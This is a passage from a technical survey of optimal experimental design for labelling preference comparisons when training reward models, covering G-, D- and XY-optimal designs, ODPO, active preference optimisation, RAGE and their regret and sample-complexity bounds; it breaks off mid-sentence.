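Much of this theory comes from linear bandits, in which a learner measures one option x at a time, observes its reward xᵀθ plus noise, and tries to find the option with the highest reward. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, compare two fixed ways of dividing the measurements among the options. The G-allocation minimises the largest variance among the estimated rewards of single options. The XY-allocation minimises the largest variance among the estimated differences in reward between options, since the learner needs only these differences to find the best option. They describe the XY-allocation as a transductive variant of G-optimal design and credit that idea to Yu, Bi and Tresp.

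Fiez and colleagues then let the options that a learner can measure differ from the options it must choose among, and named this problem the transductive linear bandit. One of their examples is drug discovery, where the compounds and doses that a laboratory can test may differ from those that patients can safely take. (Both groups also give adaptive algorithms, which discard losing options and concentrate on small reward gaps.)

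In this setting, G-optimality over single options controls the wrong quantity, the variance of each option's estimate rather than the variance of the differences between them. By the triangle inequality, the variance of a difference is at most four times the largest single-option variance, but it can be far smaller. Soare and colleagues give the example of two options with features (1, 0) and (1 − ε, 0). All the measurements should go to the first option, which makes the largest single-option variance 1 and the variance of the difference ε². With ε = 0.1, the bound of 4 is 400 times too large. Most of the uncertainty about the two options is shared, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Fiez and colleagues call the G-optimal design "woefully loose" for this reason.

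This criticism does not apply to reward models trained on comparisons, because each query is already a difference and the shared part has cancelled. When the query pool is also the target set, as in Scheid and colleagues' method, and the Fisher weights are equal, the XY-problem is G-optimal design over the pairs. The G-, D- and static XY-designs then coincide, and the design value is d.

This also holds when the target set T doesn't match the pool exactly, provided that T contains every pair the D-optimal design labels and no target has γ above 1. The upper bound then gives ρ(T) ≤ d. For the lower bound, let M* be the D-optimal information matrix and M the matrix of any other design. The average of the other design's variances, weighted by the D-optimal shares, is trace(M⁻¹M*). The eigenvalues of M⁻¹M* have a geometric mean of at least 1 because M* has the largest determinant. Their arithmetic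 mean is no smaller, so the trace is at least d, and at least one target has variance d or more.

Removing pairs of near-identical responses from the target list therefore saves no labels if the D-optimal design was already ignoring them. Adding unaskable pairs is also free as long as their γ is at most 1. A transductive design can only save labels when the target list leaves out some of the pairs that the D-optimal design would label, or when some targets lie outside the convex shape around the pool. (Unequal Fisher weights can also separate the designs, as in the example with a reward gap of 4.)

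### Targets that annotators cannot compare

Some targets lie outside the span of the query pool, so γ is infinite and no budget is large enough. The most common such target is the reward difference between responses to different prompts. In Zhu and colleagues' two-response example, the labels carry no information about the weight on the first feature, so they can't determine this difference if the two responses differ in that feature.

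Adding a prompt whose own responses differ in the first feature would bring that difference into the span. With thousands of prompts and one shared list of features, the differences within prompts may well span every direction, and the formula then gives a finite variance for any difference between prompts. This variance depends on the linear model's assumption that no prompt has its own constant added to all its rewards. If the true rewards include such constants, the estimate misses the difference between them, and the error bar does not account for this. Only comparisons across prompts would correct the estimate.

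Regularisation can also hide the fact that a target is not estimable. Scheid and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, κI, to the sum of zzᵀ over all labels, which makes the sum invertible. If a target has a component of length u outside the span of the z vectors, its computed variance is finite but never falls below u²/κ, however many labels annotators provide, whereas the variance of an estimable target falls as 1/n. Fiez and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the available measurements span the whole space.

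For prompts that arrive after the labelling, the guarantee depends on γ, which the developer can compute for each new pair once the responses exist. A G-optimal design keeps the variance of any pair v at or below d × γ(v)², so a new pair with γ of at most 1 has the same guarantee as the pool. With γ = 1.5, the bound is 2.25 times as large. A new pair outside the span of the pool has no guarantee.

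Scheid and colleagues prove an impossibility result for a stricter version of this problem. Prompts arrive one at a time, each with its own set of responses, and an algorithm must choose one pair for labelling before it sees the next prompt. At the end, the algorithm uses the learned reward to pick a response to every prompt. It is scored by its *simple regret*, the true reward lost on the worst prompt. For some sequences of response sets, every algorithm's regret stays above a positive constant, regardless of the number of labels.

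Their construction needs only two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂. Every prompt except the last has the responses e₁ and −e₁, and the last has e₂ and −e₂. The true weight vector is either e₂ or −e₂. Either way, the two responses to each earlier prompt have equal reward, so their labels are coin flips and carry no information about the true vector. Only the last prompt is informative, and it gets one label. The reward gap there is 2, so the label is wrong about 12% of the time, and choosing the wrong response lowers the reward by 2. The best an algorithm can do is follow the label, which gives an expected regret of about 0.24 regardless of the number of prompts.

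The result depends on prompts arriving in an adversarial order. A developer who collected all the prompts first could give half the labels to the last one, and the regret would shrink towards zero as the budget grew. In Scheid and colleagues' main method, the full pool is likewise available before labelling begins. If prompts came at random from a stable source, a direction that mattered for 5% of future prompts would also appear in about 5% of the earlier ones. The theorem is more relevant to deployments where users start asking for something new, because labels on the old prompts may then carry no information about the new ones.

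### Computing the shares and rounding them

The optimisation resembles the procedure for D-optimal designs, with a different rule for choosing the next query. The designer computes the variance of every target and finds the worst one, v. Moving a small fraction of the labels to query z changes the variance of v at the rate

vᵀM⁻¹v − (zᵀM⁻¹v)².

The most useful query is therefore the one with the largest (zᵀM⁻¹v)². Here zᵀM⁻¹v is proportional to the covariance between the estimated reward differences of z and v, so a query is useful when its errors covary strongly with the target's.

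In the two-feature example, the target (1, 1) has variance 2.4 under the D-optimal shares. The squared terms are 1.44 for (1, 0), 1.44 for (0, 1) and 4.67 for (1, 0.8). Only the last exceeds 2.4, so only moving labels to that query lowers the target's variance. Moving 70% of the labels there brings the variance to 1.6 in one step, close to the optimum of 1.44. For a single target, the designer can stop when no squared term exceeds the target's variance.

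With several targets, improving the worst one often makes another the worst, so large steps overshoot. Fiez and colleagues use steps that shrink as 2/(k + 2), where k is the step count, and stop after 1,000 steps or when the shares change by less than 1%. At the optimum, several targets are usually tied for worst, and the stopping rule then applies to a weighted average of their squared terms, for some choice of weights.

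Finding the best whole-number allocation of labels is NP-hard, as Soare and colleagues note, so designers round the shares. The standard procedure, which they use, starts by giving each pair (n − p/2) × λ(z) labels, rounded up, where n is the total number of labels, p is the number of different pairs in the design, and λ(z) is the pair's share. If the total isn't n, the designer adds labels one at a time where the count is lowest relative to the share, or removes them where it is highest. Rounding increases the worst variance by a fraction of at most about p/n, for any target set. For 800 labels spread evenly over 36 pairs, the first step gives each pair 22 labels, and the remaining eight labels go to eight of the pairs. The worst variance is then at most about 1% above the ideal.

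The guarantee is much less useful in high dimensions. With 4,096 features, a G-optimal design could need 42 million labels to limit the loss to 20%. Fiez and colleagues describe a newer procedure that needs 180d/ε² labels for a loss of ε, or about 18 million here. They add that the constant 180 is probably unnecessary, and without it the procedure would need about 100,000. A design for a single target is easier to round because it needs at most d pairs, so the standard procedure stays within a 20% loss with about 20,000 labels.

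Soare and colleagues also describe a greedy method that avoids shares. It adds one label at a time to the query that most reduces the largest variance among the targets. This is simpler to implement, but they warn that it may lose more efficiency than rounding an optimised design.

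## The case for covering every response pair

Choosing a narrower target set requires information that developers often lack before labelling starts. Targeting close contests requires rough estimates of the rewards, and targeting the responses a trained model will give requires some idea of how that model will behave. Targeting every askable pair requires neither. The design then depends only on the difference vectors, which developers can compute from unlabelled responses, so they can send all the questions to annotators in one batch.

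Scheid and colleagues argue that waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is impractical with human annotators. They also want a method that works for any pool, because it is hard to justify any assumption about how the features of model-written text are distributed. They point out that comparing two poor responses at this stage harms nobody, so a designer can choose questions purely for the information in the labels. Comparing the two best responses to a prompt may even provide little information, if their features are nearly the same.

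Covering the pool also gives some protection when the later policy (the trained model's way of choosing responses) is unknown, because the variance bound for the pool holds for any new pair with γ of at most 1.

### From prediction variance to regret

Scheid and colleagues call their method ODPO. The developer forms the difference vectors of all pairs within each prompt and runs the Frank–Wolfe algorithm until the largest prediction variance is at most 1.5d, which is 50% above the optimum. Each pair gets its share of the n labels, rounded up. After the annotators answer, the developer fits θ once, by maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large weights. If the fitted vector is longer than 1, the developer replaces it with the vector of length at most 1 whose predictions are closest to those of the fitted vector. The developer then picks the response with the highest estimated reward for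 each prompt.

Scheid and colleagues score the method by its simple regret. They rejected scoring it by how often it finds the best response, because two responses can be so nearly tied that no realistic number of labels separates them, and choosing the slightly worse one does almost no harm. They also rejected the distance between the features of the chosen response and those of the best one, because that distance is a poor guide to quality.

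Their analysis assumes that θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds 2. Let v be the difference vector of the best response minus the chosen one, on the worst prompt. The learned reward ranks the chosen response at least as high, so θ̂ᵀv is at most zero. Therefore

θ*ᵀv ≤ (θ* − θ̂)ᵀv ≤ √( (θ* − θ̂)ᵀV(θ* − θ̂) ) × √( vᵀV⁻¹v ),

where V = κI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ sums over all n labels. The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz.

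The design controls the last factor. Since v belongs to the pool, vᵀV⁻¹v is at most 1.5d/n. The other factor measures the error of the whole weight vector, and with high probability it is at most 20 times a quantity that grows like √(d log n). A factor of 10 comes from lopsided labels, since the Fisher weight at a reward gap of 2 is only about 0.1. The remaining factor of 2 comes from replacing fits that are too long. Multiplying the two factors gives a regret of order d/√n, up to a logarithm. For large d, the bound that Scheid and colleagues state is roughly

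30 × (d/√n) × √log(4n/d).

It requires n to be at least d², which is enough to give every pair in an optimal design a label.

Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Take any rule for choosing n questions from the pool and any way of using the answers. If d is at least 16 and n is at least d², there is some set of responses and some θ* for which the expected regret is at least

d·e⁻⁵ / (4√n).

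The two bounds depend on d and n in the same way apart from the logarithm, so no other method can improve on ODPO's rate for every possible pool. But their constants are far apart. With 4,096 features and 68 billion labels, the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is about 0.00003.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

Das and colleagues pursue the same goal by choosing one question at a time. In their method, Active Preference Optimization, the developer refits the reward after every label, recomputes the variance of every pair using the current estimates of the Fisher weights, and asks about the pair with the largest variance. After the last round, the developer averages the reward estimates from all rounds and picks the response with the highest reward under that average.

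In each round, no target has a higher variance than the pair in question. A label on a high-variance pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by a large factor, and the determinant can't keep growing that fast, because n labels with bounded features can raise it only to about the d-th power of n/d. High variances therefore die out. Over n rounds, the variances of the chosen pairs add up to at most a multiple of d log n, so they average about d log(n)/n. If w_min is the smallest Fisher weight that any pair could have, the regret is of order

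d / √(n × w_min),

up to logarithms and a factor that grows with the permitted length of θ*. Das and colleagues believe that the dependence on w_min is unavoidable when the score is a loss of reward rather than an error in choice probabilities. ODPO's bound depends on w_min more strongly, in proportion to 1/w_min. Because Scheid and colleagues assume that gaps never exceed 2, this factor is at most about 10 and forms part of their constant 20.

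Scheid and colleagues' objection to waiting for each answer applies to this method, because the answers affect the choice of questions, though only through the estimated Fisher weights. Das and colleagues drop those weights in the practical version to save computation. The choice then depends only on the difference vectors, so a developer with fixed features could work out the whole sequence of questions before collecting any labels. Always adding a label to the highest-variance pair is a Frank–Wolfe procedure for the D-optimal design, with a step of about 1/t in round t, so the practical version is close to a fixed design over all pairs.

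It differs in that the developer selects a whole batch of high-variance pairs before updating the variances. This may hurt, because a batch can fill up with pairs that point in nearly the same direction. Updating the variances after every selection would prevent this and requires no labels.

Das and colleagues' theorem against random sampling builds on their example with one odd prompt among N. They set the reward gap on every prompt to log(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. With n random labels, there is at least a 1 − 2n/N chance that none falls on the odd prompt and all favour the better response. When this happens, the fitted model ranks the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order. For 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the regret is 11.5.

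The argument doesn't need the gap to grow with the number of prompts, an assumption that looks contrived. For any fixed gap, a penalised fit sets the second weight to zero when no label gives information about it, and still ranks the odd prompt backwards as long as it ranks the common prompts correctly. A D-optimal design would protect that one prompt, but it would give it half of all labels, which doubles the variance on the other 99,999.

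Searching the whole pool can take a lot of computation. With 4,096 features, computing the variance for one pair takes about 17 million multiplications, so one pass over 660,000 pairs takes about 11 trillion. The number of possible questions grows much faster when people rank several items at once. There are 166 million ways to choose three items out of 1,000. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) takes the differences between all items as targets and speeds up Frank–Wolfe by checking only a random sample of questions at each step. It also updates the inverse matrix after each step instead of recomputing it. For rankings of a fixed length, its bound on the average squared error is of order d²/n, the square of ODPO's rate.

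### Annotators with a stake in the outcome

Covering every pair is further justified when the people who answer can profit from lying. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who must divide a resource among agents with private costs, such as a grid operator who needs households to shift their electricity use. A household can more easily say which of two schedules it prefers than put a price on either. The planner therefore asks each household a fixed list of comparisons, chosen by D-optimal design, fits a linear cost function to its answers, and then picks the allocation with the lowest total estimated cost.

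The payments follow the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule from auction theory. Let h(a) be the estimated cost of allocation a to everyone except one particular household. That household receives the lowest value that h could take, minus h at the chosen allocation. Its own answers can't change the first term. Suppose that honest answers would lead to allocation a and a lie would lead to a′. If the household's true cost is c and the planner's estimate from honest answers is ĉ, the gain from lying is

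[h(a) + c(a)] − [h(a′) + c(a′)] ≤ [ĉ(a′) − ĉ(a)] − [c(a′) − c(a)].

The inequality holds because the planner would have chosen a to minimise h + ĉ. The right-hand side is the error in one estimated cost difference, so the household can gain no more than that error. The planner can't predict which allocation a lie would produce, so it needs every estimated difference to be accurate.

Landolt and colleagues bound every such error by ε, which is of order d/√K up to logarithms, when each household answers K comparisons and K exceeds d(d + 1)/2. The bound holds even with infinitely many possible allocations. An honest household loses at most ε by taking part, and if all N households are honest, the total cost is within about Nε of the minimum. Because the list of questions is fixed, a household can't use its early answers to influence which questions come later. The method suits small problems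 best. Each household must answer at least 56 questions with ten features, and tens of thousands with a few hundred.

### Counting pairs instead of directions

The factor d in ODPO's regret bound is larger than most pools require. One √d comes from the prediction variance, which no design can reduce for the worst pair. The other comes from bounding the weight vector's error in every direction of feature space, including directions in which no pair differs.

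A developer needs to cover only the L pairs in the pool. Allowing each pair a failure chance of δ/L keeps the total chance of failure below δ, and this union bound replaces the second √d with roughly √log L. The worst error then has order √(d log L)/√n. With 4,096 features and a million pairs, √(d log L) is 238, compared with 4,096 for the original factor of d. Leaving constants aside, the developer needs nearly 300 times fewer labels for the same guarantee. For the nine nearly tied responses, the factors are 5.4 and 8, so the choice of bound matters little.

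Under the large-sample approximation with 4,096 features, 410,000 labels bring the standard error on every near-tied pair to 0.2. Intervals that cover a million pairs at once with 95% confidence are then about ±1.1, while intervals from the whole-vector bound are about ±13, which is too wide to be useful.

The union bound also covers some pairs outside the pool. The error on a new pair v is at most γ(v) times the worst error in the pool, so the same bound holds for any new pair with γ(v) ≤ 1.

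*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the single-pair bound required here for yes-or-no labels. The error on a fixed target is at most 3.5 times its standard error times √log(2(2 + m)/δ), where m is the number of different pairs that annotators judged. The theorem holds only for questions fixed in advance, but the comparable bound for adaptive questions, which the paper cites, has an extra factor of √d. Sending all the questions in one batch therefore permits a sharper guarantee than Das and colleagues have for their sequential method. Scheid and colleagues don't use this advantage, because their proof relies on a bound that would also hold for adaptive questions, even though ODPO never asks any.

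None of this contradicts the lower bound of order d, because the pool in that proof is enormous. It has one prompt and a response for every combination of d yes-or-no attributes, so each feature is either 1/√d or −1/√d. Each true weight is either √(d/n) or −√(d/n). Changing the sign of one weight shifts the reward gap in any question by at most 4/√n, so even n labels carry only a limited amount of information about that sign. Averaged over all possible weight vectors, any method gets each sign wrong with probability at least e⁻⁵/4. The proof counts a loss of 1/√n for each wrong sign, and d signs add up to the stated bound. (One step assumes that no reward gap exceeds 1/2, which takes n ≥ 16d² rather than d². With fewer labels than that, the exponent could fall from −5 to about −9.5, but the rate stays the same.)

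With 16 attributes, this pool has 65,536 responses and 2.1 billion pairs. With 4,096 attributes, the number of responses has 1,234 digits. In this pool, log L is proportional to d, so √(d log L) is also of order d and the two results agree.

The lower bound therefore matters when responses to one prompt combine many independent qualities in every possible way, so that small errors about each quality add up in a single choice. A pool of a million pairs can include every combination of at most ten attributes. If the directions are spread over separate prompts, the errors don't add up. For example, 4,096 prompts with two responses each, all differing in separate directions, give √(d log L) = 185. The bound may matter more for the full range of texts a language model could write, since they may well vary independently in hundreds of ways.

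### How many labels the theorem needs

Jun and colleagues' bound applies only once the estimates are already precise. The squared standard error of every labelled pair must be at most 1/g, where

g = d + log(6(2 + m)/δ).

Smith's averaging argument turns this into a minimum number of labels. If H is the sum of wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ over all labels, then the terms wᵢ × zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ add up to d. No Fisher weight exceeds 1/4, so at least one labelled pair has a squared standard error of 4d/n or more. The condition therefore needs

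n ≥ 4dg,

whatever the design. A D-optimal design over near-tied pairs comes close to this minimum, and lopsided pairs raise it.

Zhao and Jun restate the theorem with a much larger g, 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)). The larger version is presumably safer, because the original proof covers the space of directions with a fine grid, which typically produces a term like d log 6. The table compares the two versions for a single target at 95% confidence, assuming near ties and labels on every pair in the pool.

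| Requirement | Nine responses (d = 8, 36 pairs) | Large embedding (d = 4,096, a million pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 0.2 on every pair | 800 labels | 410,000 labels |
| Condition as Jun and colleagues state it | 530 | 67 million |
| Condition as Zhao and Jun restate it | 43,000 | 7.7 billion |
| ODPO's regret bound falls below 2 | 190,000 | 68 billion |

ODPO's assumptions already limit the regret to 2, so its bound starts to be informative at the last row. Covering a million targets instead of one barely changes the figures in the right-hand column.

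So neither guarantee applies to a large embedding at a realistic budget. Zhao and Jun's version of the condition holds only once the standard error on the labelled pairs is at most 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the 0.2 that a developer might aim for. Adding a penalty to the fit would remove the condition, but Jun and colleagues note that this brings back the extra √d.

The true requirement may be far lower. In experiments, Jun and colleagues found that the squared standard errors had to be below some constant, but found no case where the limit had to shrink as d grew. If a limit of 1 were enough, 4,096 features would need only about 16,000 labels. Jun and colleagues leave the best possible condition as an open problem.

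The comparison between designs still holds at ordinary budgets, because the prediction variances depend only on matrices, not on the number of labels. The large-sample formula can also still estimate the size of the error. With 100,000 labels and 4,096 features, it gives a standard error of about 0.4 on the worst near-tied pair, although no theorem here confirms that figure.

A developer who wants a proven guarantee can compress the features first. Jun and colleagues reduced 960 image features to 25 for an experiment on simulated comparisons of shoes, mainly to save computation. With 25 features and 325 different pairs, the minimum is about 3,600 labels under their version of the condition and 340,000 under Zhao and Jun's. Even then, the condition determined how many labels the algorithms collected in two of the four tasks, where they all stopped as soon as they had met it, after about 230,000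 comparisons. The theorem's error bound also assumes that the 25 remaining features can express the true reward, so it leaves out any error that compression introduces.

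## The case for aiming at the best response or at the order of each pair

A design that covers every pair aims for the same standard error on all of them, but whether an error changes a decision depends on the reward gap. An error of 0.5 can reverse a lead of 0.1 but not a lead of 2. Some researchers therefore judge a learned reward by the decisions it gets right, and want the most precision where the gaps are small. Soare et al. and Fiez et al. want to identify the best option. In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026), which has also appeared as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun want the learned reward to order every pair correctly.

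### Dividing each target by its gap

The weight vectors θ under which a given response to a prompt is the best form a cone, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. As labels accumulate, the confidence region for θ shrinks. Once the region lies entirely inside one cone, every plausible θ gives the same best response, and the developer can stop collecting labels.

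Soare and colleagues turn this picture into a design. Let v be the difference vector of the best response minus a rival, and let Δ(v) = θ*ᵀv be its lead. The learned reward ranks the best response first if the error on each of these differences is smaller than the lead. With n labels and design λ, the error is at most C√(vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v/n), where C combines the confidence factor and the noise factor. The stopping condition is therefore

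C √( vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v / n ) ≤ Δ(v) for every rival,

which rearranges to

n ≥ C² × max over rivals of vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v / Δ(v)².

The ideal design minimises this maximum. The minimum, ψ*, is the design value ρ(T) of a transductive problem whose targets are the vectors v/Δ(v), so the variance of a rival that trails by 0.1 counts 100 times as much as that of one that trails by 1.

This criterion differs from G-optimality over all pairs in that it ignores pairs of losing responses and weights the remaining pairs by their gaps. In the nine-response example, ignoring the losing pairs saves little. Suppose the developer wants equal precision on the eight differences between the best response and its rivals. The rivals are interchangeable, so some optimal design gives each pair that includes the best response the same share a, and each other pair the same share b. The resistor network then gives every best-versus-rival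 difference the variance

(a + b) / (a(a + 8b)).

Since 8a + 28b = 1, the smallest possible target variance is 6.25, at a = 1/15 and b = 1/60. A standard error of 0.2 on the eight targets then takes 625 labels instead of 800, but the variance of the other pairs rises from 8 to 10. Giving all the labels to pairs that include the best response would bring the target variance back to 8, because there would be no indirect evidence from comparisons between rivals. With k rivals, the smallest target variance is (k − 1 + √(k + 1))²/(2k). Equal shares over all pairs give a variance of k, so the saving is less than half however many responses the prompt has.

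Gap weighting saves much more. If the nine rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.5, neighbours in the ranking differ by 1/16. A standard error of at most half the gap on each target leaves about a 2% chance of getting the order wrong on any one of them. For near ties, reaching that standard error takes 16 × variance / gap² labels. The hardest target is the comparison between the best response and its closest rival. Separating these two takes about 33,000 labels with equal shares over all 36 pairs, and 25,600 with the unweighted best-versus-rest design.

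Another design compares the best response with each rival and gives each comparison a share of the labels proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two responses. The closest rival gets 65% of the labels and the furthest gets 1%. All eight targets then reach the required precision together, after about 6,300 labels. For this design, the maximum in the formula equals the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals. Soare and colleagues show that the same sum, up to a factor of 2, determines how many measurements a learner needs to find the best of several unrelated options when it measures them one at a time.

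A developer can't use this design at the start, because it requires knowing which response is best and by how much. It also has no advantage when every other response is worse by the same amount, since all the weights are then equal. Soare and colleagues therefore find that even a plain G-optimal allocation is optimal in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### A lower bound, and an algorithm that nearly reaches it

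Fiez and colleagues prove that ψ* also limits strategies that adapt to the answers. Suppose a rival trails the best option by Δ(v). Subtracting

Δ(v) M⁻¹v / (vᵀM⁻¹v)

from θ* closes that gap exactly. The change alters the expected answers to the queries, and the mean square of these alterations, weighted by the design, is Δ(v)²/(vᵀM⁻¹v). If this number is small, the answers look almost the same under both weight vectors, although the slightest further change would give a different winner.

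An algorithm that must be right with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible θ needs enough measurements to tell the two apart. With normal noise of variance 1, the expected number of measurements is at least

ψ* × log(1/(2.4δ)).

The logarithm is about 2.1 when δ is 5%. The proof omits a factor of 1/2 in the divergence between two normal distributions, and restoring it doubles the bound. A designer who knew θ* could succeed with about 4ψ* log(K/δ) measurements, where K is the number of options.

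Their algorithm, Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination (RAGE), gets close to this without knowing θ*. It keeps a list of surviving options, which at first contains all of them. In round t, the learner does the following:

1. Compute the static XY-design for all differences between survivors, and its design value ρ.
2. Collect 8 × 4^(t+1) × (1 + ε) × ρ × log(K²t²/δ) measurements, where ε is the permitted rounding loss.
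3. Fit θ by least squares to this round's measurements alone.
4. Drop every option that some other survivor beats by at least 1/2^(t+2) in estimated reward.

The learner takes enough measurements that, with high probability, every estimated difference between the remaining options is within 1/2^(t+2) of the truth. It therefore keeps the best option and drops every option that is worse by more than 1/2^(t+1). The next round halves the permitted error. A dropped option is no longer a target, but the learner may still measure it if that helps to separate the remaining options.

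With nine evenly spaced rewards and near ties, at most five responses remain after the first round, three after the second, two after the third and one after the fourth. Halving the error for the same targets takes four times as many labels, but the design value falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 as the list shrinks, so each round needs only about twice as many labels as the one before. Ignoring logarithms, the four rounds together need less than a quarter of the labels a static design would need to reach the last round's precision.

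The same reasoning gives the general guarantee. Every option that survives to round t trails the best option by at most 1/2^t, so 4^t times its variance against the best option is at most that variance divided by its squared gap. By the triangle inequality, the variance of a difference between two surviving options is at most four times the larger of their variances against the best option. Each round therefore takes at most 128(1 + ε)ψ* measurements times a logarithmic factor, or the minimum needed for rounding if that is larger. There are about log₂(1/Δ_min) rounds, where Δ_min is the smallest gap.

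For a reward model, each round would be one batch of questions. Running four or five batches is much more practical than waiting for each answer before choosing the next question, but a developer who wants a single batch cannot use the method. RAGE also wastes data, because it ignores measurements from earlier rounds when it fits θ. Fiez and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an algorithm that uses all the measurements.

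### Fixed, phased and fully adaptive designs

RAGE fits each round separately to avoid the extra factor of √d in the general confidence bound for adaptive questions. An interval that is √d times as wide takes d times as many measurements to shrink to the same size. As Soare and colleagues point out, a fully adaptive strategy can therefore finish no sooner than a fixed one, even if it chooses excellent questions.

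Soare and colleagues' algorithm, XY-adaptive allocation, also works in phases. It keeps the design fixed during each phase, which ends when the largest squared standard error among the surviving differences is a tenth of its value at the end of the previous phase. In their analysis, the algorithm rebuilds the survivor list from the full set after every phase, so its guarantee includes a second term, the number of measurements needed to settle every contest between two losing options. RAGE drops losing options permanently, and its guarantee doesn't have this term.

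To compare the strategies, Soare and colleagues built a problem in which the two best options are nearly tied. It has five features and six options: the unit vectors e₁ to e₅ and a copy of e₁ rotated by 0.01 radians towards e₂. The true weights are (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), so e₁ leads its rotated copy by only 0.0001 and the other options by 2. The top two options differ almost entirely along e₂, so e₂ is the most useful option to measure, although its own reward is zero. The table shows the average number of measurements over 100 runs, at 95% confidence.

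| Strategy | Measurements of e₂ | Total measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal design, which requires θ* | 41,440 | 41,652 |
| XY-adaptive | 52,713 | 52,988 |
| Static G-allocation | 28,015 | 140,075 |
| Static XY-allocation | 29,524 | 147,620 |
| Fully adaptive | 149,220 | 149,964 |

XY-adaptive needed 27% more measurements than the ideal design, and both static allocations needed more than three times as many. The static XY-allocation did slightly worse than the G-allocation, so targeting differences instead of single options did not help here without information about the gaps. The fully adaptive strategy put 99.5% of its measurements on the right option, but its wider intervals delayed stopping. A developer with a fixed label budget has no stopping rule to satisfy, so this delay would matter less in reward modelling than in the experiment. The ratios are more informative than the counts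 because the ideal design stopped when the smallest gap was about two standard errors, a much looser requirement than the one in the theorem.

Fiez and colleagues repeated this benchmark and added three others, with 20 runs of each. No algorithm returned a wrong option in any run. On the benchmark, RAGE and XY-adaptive performed about equally well. A second problem had many nearly identical options with gaps of about 0.3. LinGapE, a fully adaptive algorithm, fell behind as options were added because it measures each one at least once. It did well with few options and features, so the √d penalty need not be prohibitive in practice. On a third problem, with options placed at random on a sphere in five dimensions, RAGE needed far fewer measurements than ALBA, an elimination algorithm that computes a G-optimal design for the surviving options instead of their differences.

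The last problem that Fiez and colleagues test is transductive. The learner can measure only the unit vectors, but half of the options it must choose among are mixtures of two of them. The best option is better than the second best by 0.005 and better than the rest by 1. Fiez and colleagues plot the results without giving counts, and report a large advantage for RAGE over a static XY-allocation. The prediction variances imply that with ten features the static allocation needs about 50 times as many measurements as the ideal design, which indicates how large the advantage can be.

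They also prove that no fixed design can avoid such losses on every problem. Their Proposition 1 uses d/2 pairs of nearly identical options, and each pair has two features of its own. The true θ* equals one of the options, so that option narrowly beats its twin, and the options in all the other pairs have reward zero. A fixed design is chosen without knowing which pair contains the winner, so it must measure every pair precisely enough to tell its two options apart. If the winner leads by Δ, this takes on the order of d/Δ² measurements, whereas ψ* is at most of order d + 1/Δ². An adaptive learner first finds the right pair and then needs to tell only those two options apart. With 100 features and a lead of 0.1, d/Δ² is 10,000 and d + 1/Δ² is 200.

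This example has only one winner, but a reward model has to choose a response for every prompt. If 50 prompts each have one close contest, all 50 contests matter, so a design can't focus on just one. Adaptive designs can still save labels by dropping responses that have clearly lost within a prompt and by using fewer labels on prompts with an obvious winner. But the factor of order d in Proposition 1 overstates the savings a developer with many prompts should expect.

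### Putting every pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun start from prompts with two responses each and want the learned reward to favour the better response in every pair. With only two responses, this is the same as finding the best one. The two goals differ once a prompt has three or more responses, because ordering each pair would then make all of the prompt's pairs targets.

The argument against G- and D-optimal designs is that they depend only on the widths of confidence intervals. A wide interval for a reward difference may lie entirely above zero, so the order of the pair is already clear, while a much narrower interval may contain zero and leave the order open. Labels should go to the second kind of pair, even though the reward difference is more uncertain in the first.

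The stopping condition is the same as for the best response, except that every pair in the pool is a target. The ideal design minimises

max over the pool of zᵀM_w(λ)⁻¹z / (θ*ᵀz)²,

where M_w(λ) is the information matrix with Fisher weights. Call the minimum ρ*. Since neither the gaps nor the Fisher weights are known at the start, Zhao and Jun estimate them in stages.

The first stage is itself a G-optimal design over the whole pool, without Fisher weights. For L pairs, the number of labels in this warm-up is at least

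3dg × log(2L(L + 2)/δ) / w_min,

where g is the large constant in their version of the logistic confidence bound and w_min is the smallest Fisher weight in the pool, which the developer must know or bound from below. For the nine nearly tied responses, this comes to about 1.4 million labels at 95% confidence. The gaps have no influence on how the developer spends any of them.

The main stage works in rounds with a precision target ε, which starts at 1 and halves each time. In each round, the developer chooses the design that minimises the larger of two quantities:

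- g times the largest variance over the whole pool
- (2.4/ε)² times the largest variance over the pairs whose order is still undecided

Both variances include Fisher weights based on the previous fit. The developer then collects labels, fits the reward to this round's labels, and marks a pair as decided if its estimated gap is larger than ε.

Covering the whole pool keeps the confidence bound valid, and the undecided pairs cannot determine the design until ε falls below 2.4/√g. This threshold is about 0.066 for the nine responses and 0.0035 for the earlier example with 4,096 features and a million pairs. At a gap of 0.0035, annotators would favour the better response only 50.1% of the time. At any realistic budget, the version with a proof therefore uses its labels to cover the pool, the approach Zhao and Jun set out to improve.

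After the last round, the developer puts all the questions from the main stage to annotators again and fits the final reward to these fresh labels alone. This doubles the number of labels the main stage requires. The fresh labels are necessary because the later questions depended on earlier answers, and the confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen that way. RAGE doesn't need to repeat its questions because it only has to name a winner, and each round's fit is enough to justify that round's eliminations. Zhao and Jun instead want to return one weight vector that orders every pair correctly.

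Up to logarithms, the total number of labels is of order ρ* plus the costs of covering the pool and rounding. They compare the ρ* term with a lower bound for any strategy that orders all pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. As in Fiez and colleagues' proof, the argument finds the smallest change in θ that would reverse one pair. The result is that at least

8 w_B ρ* × log(1/(2.4δ))

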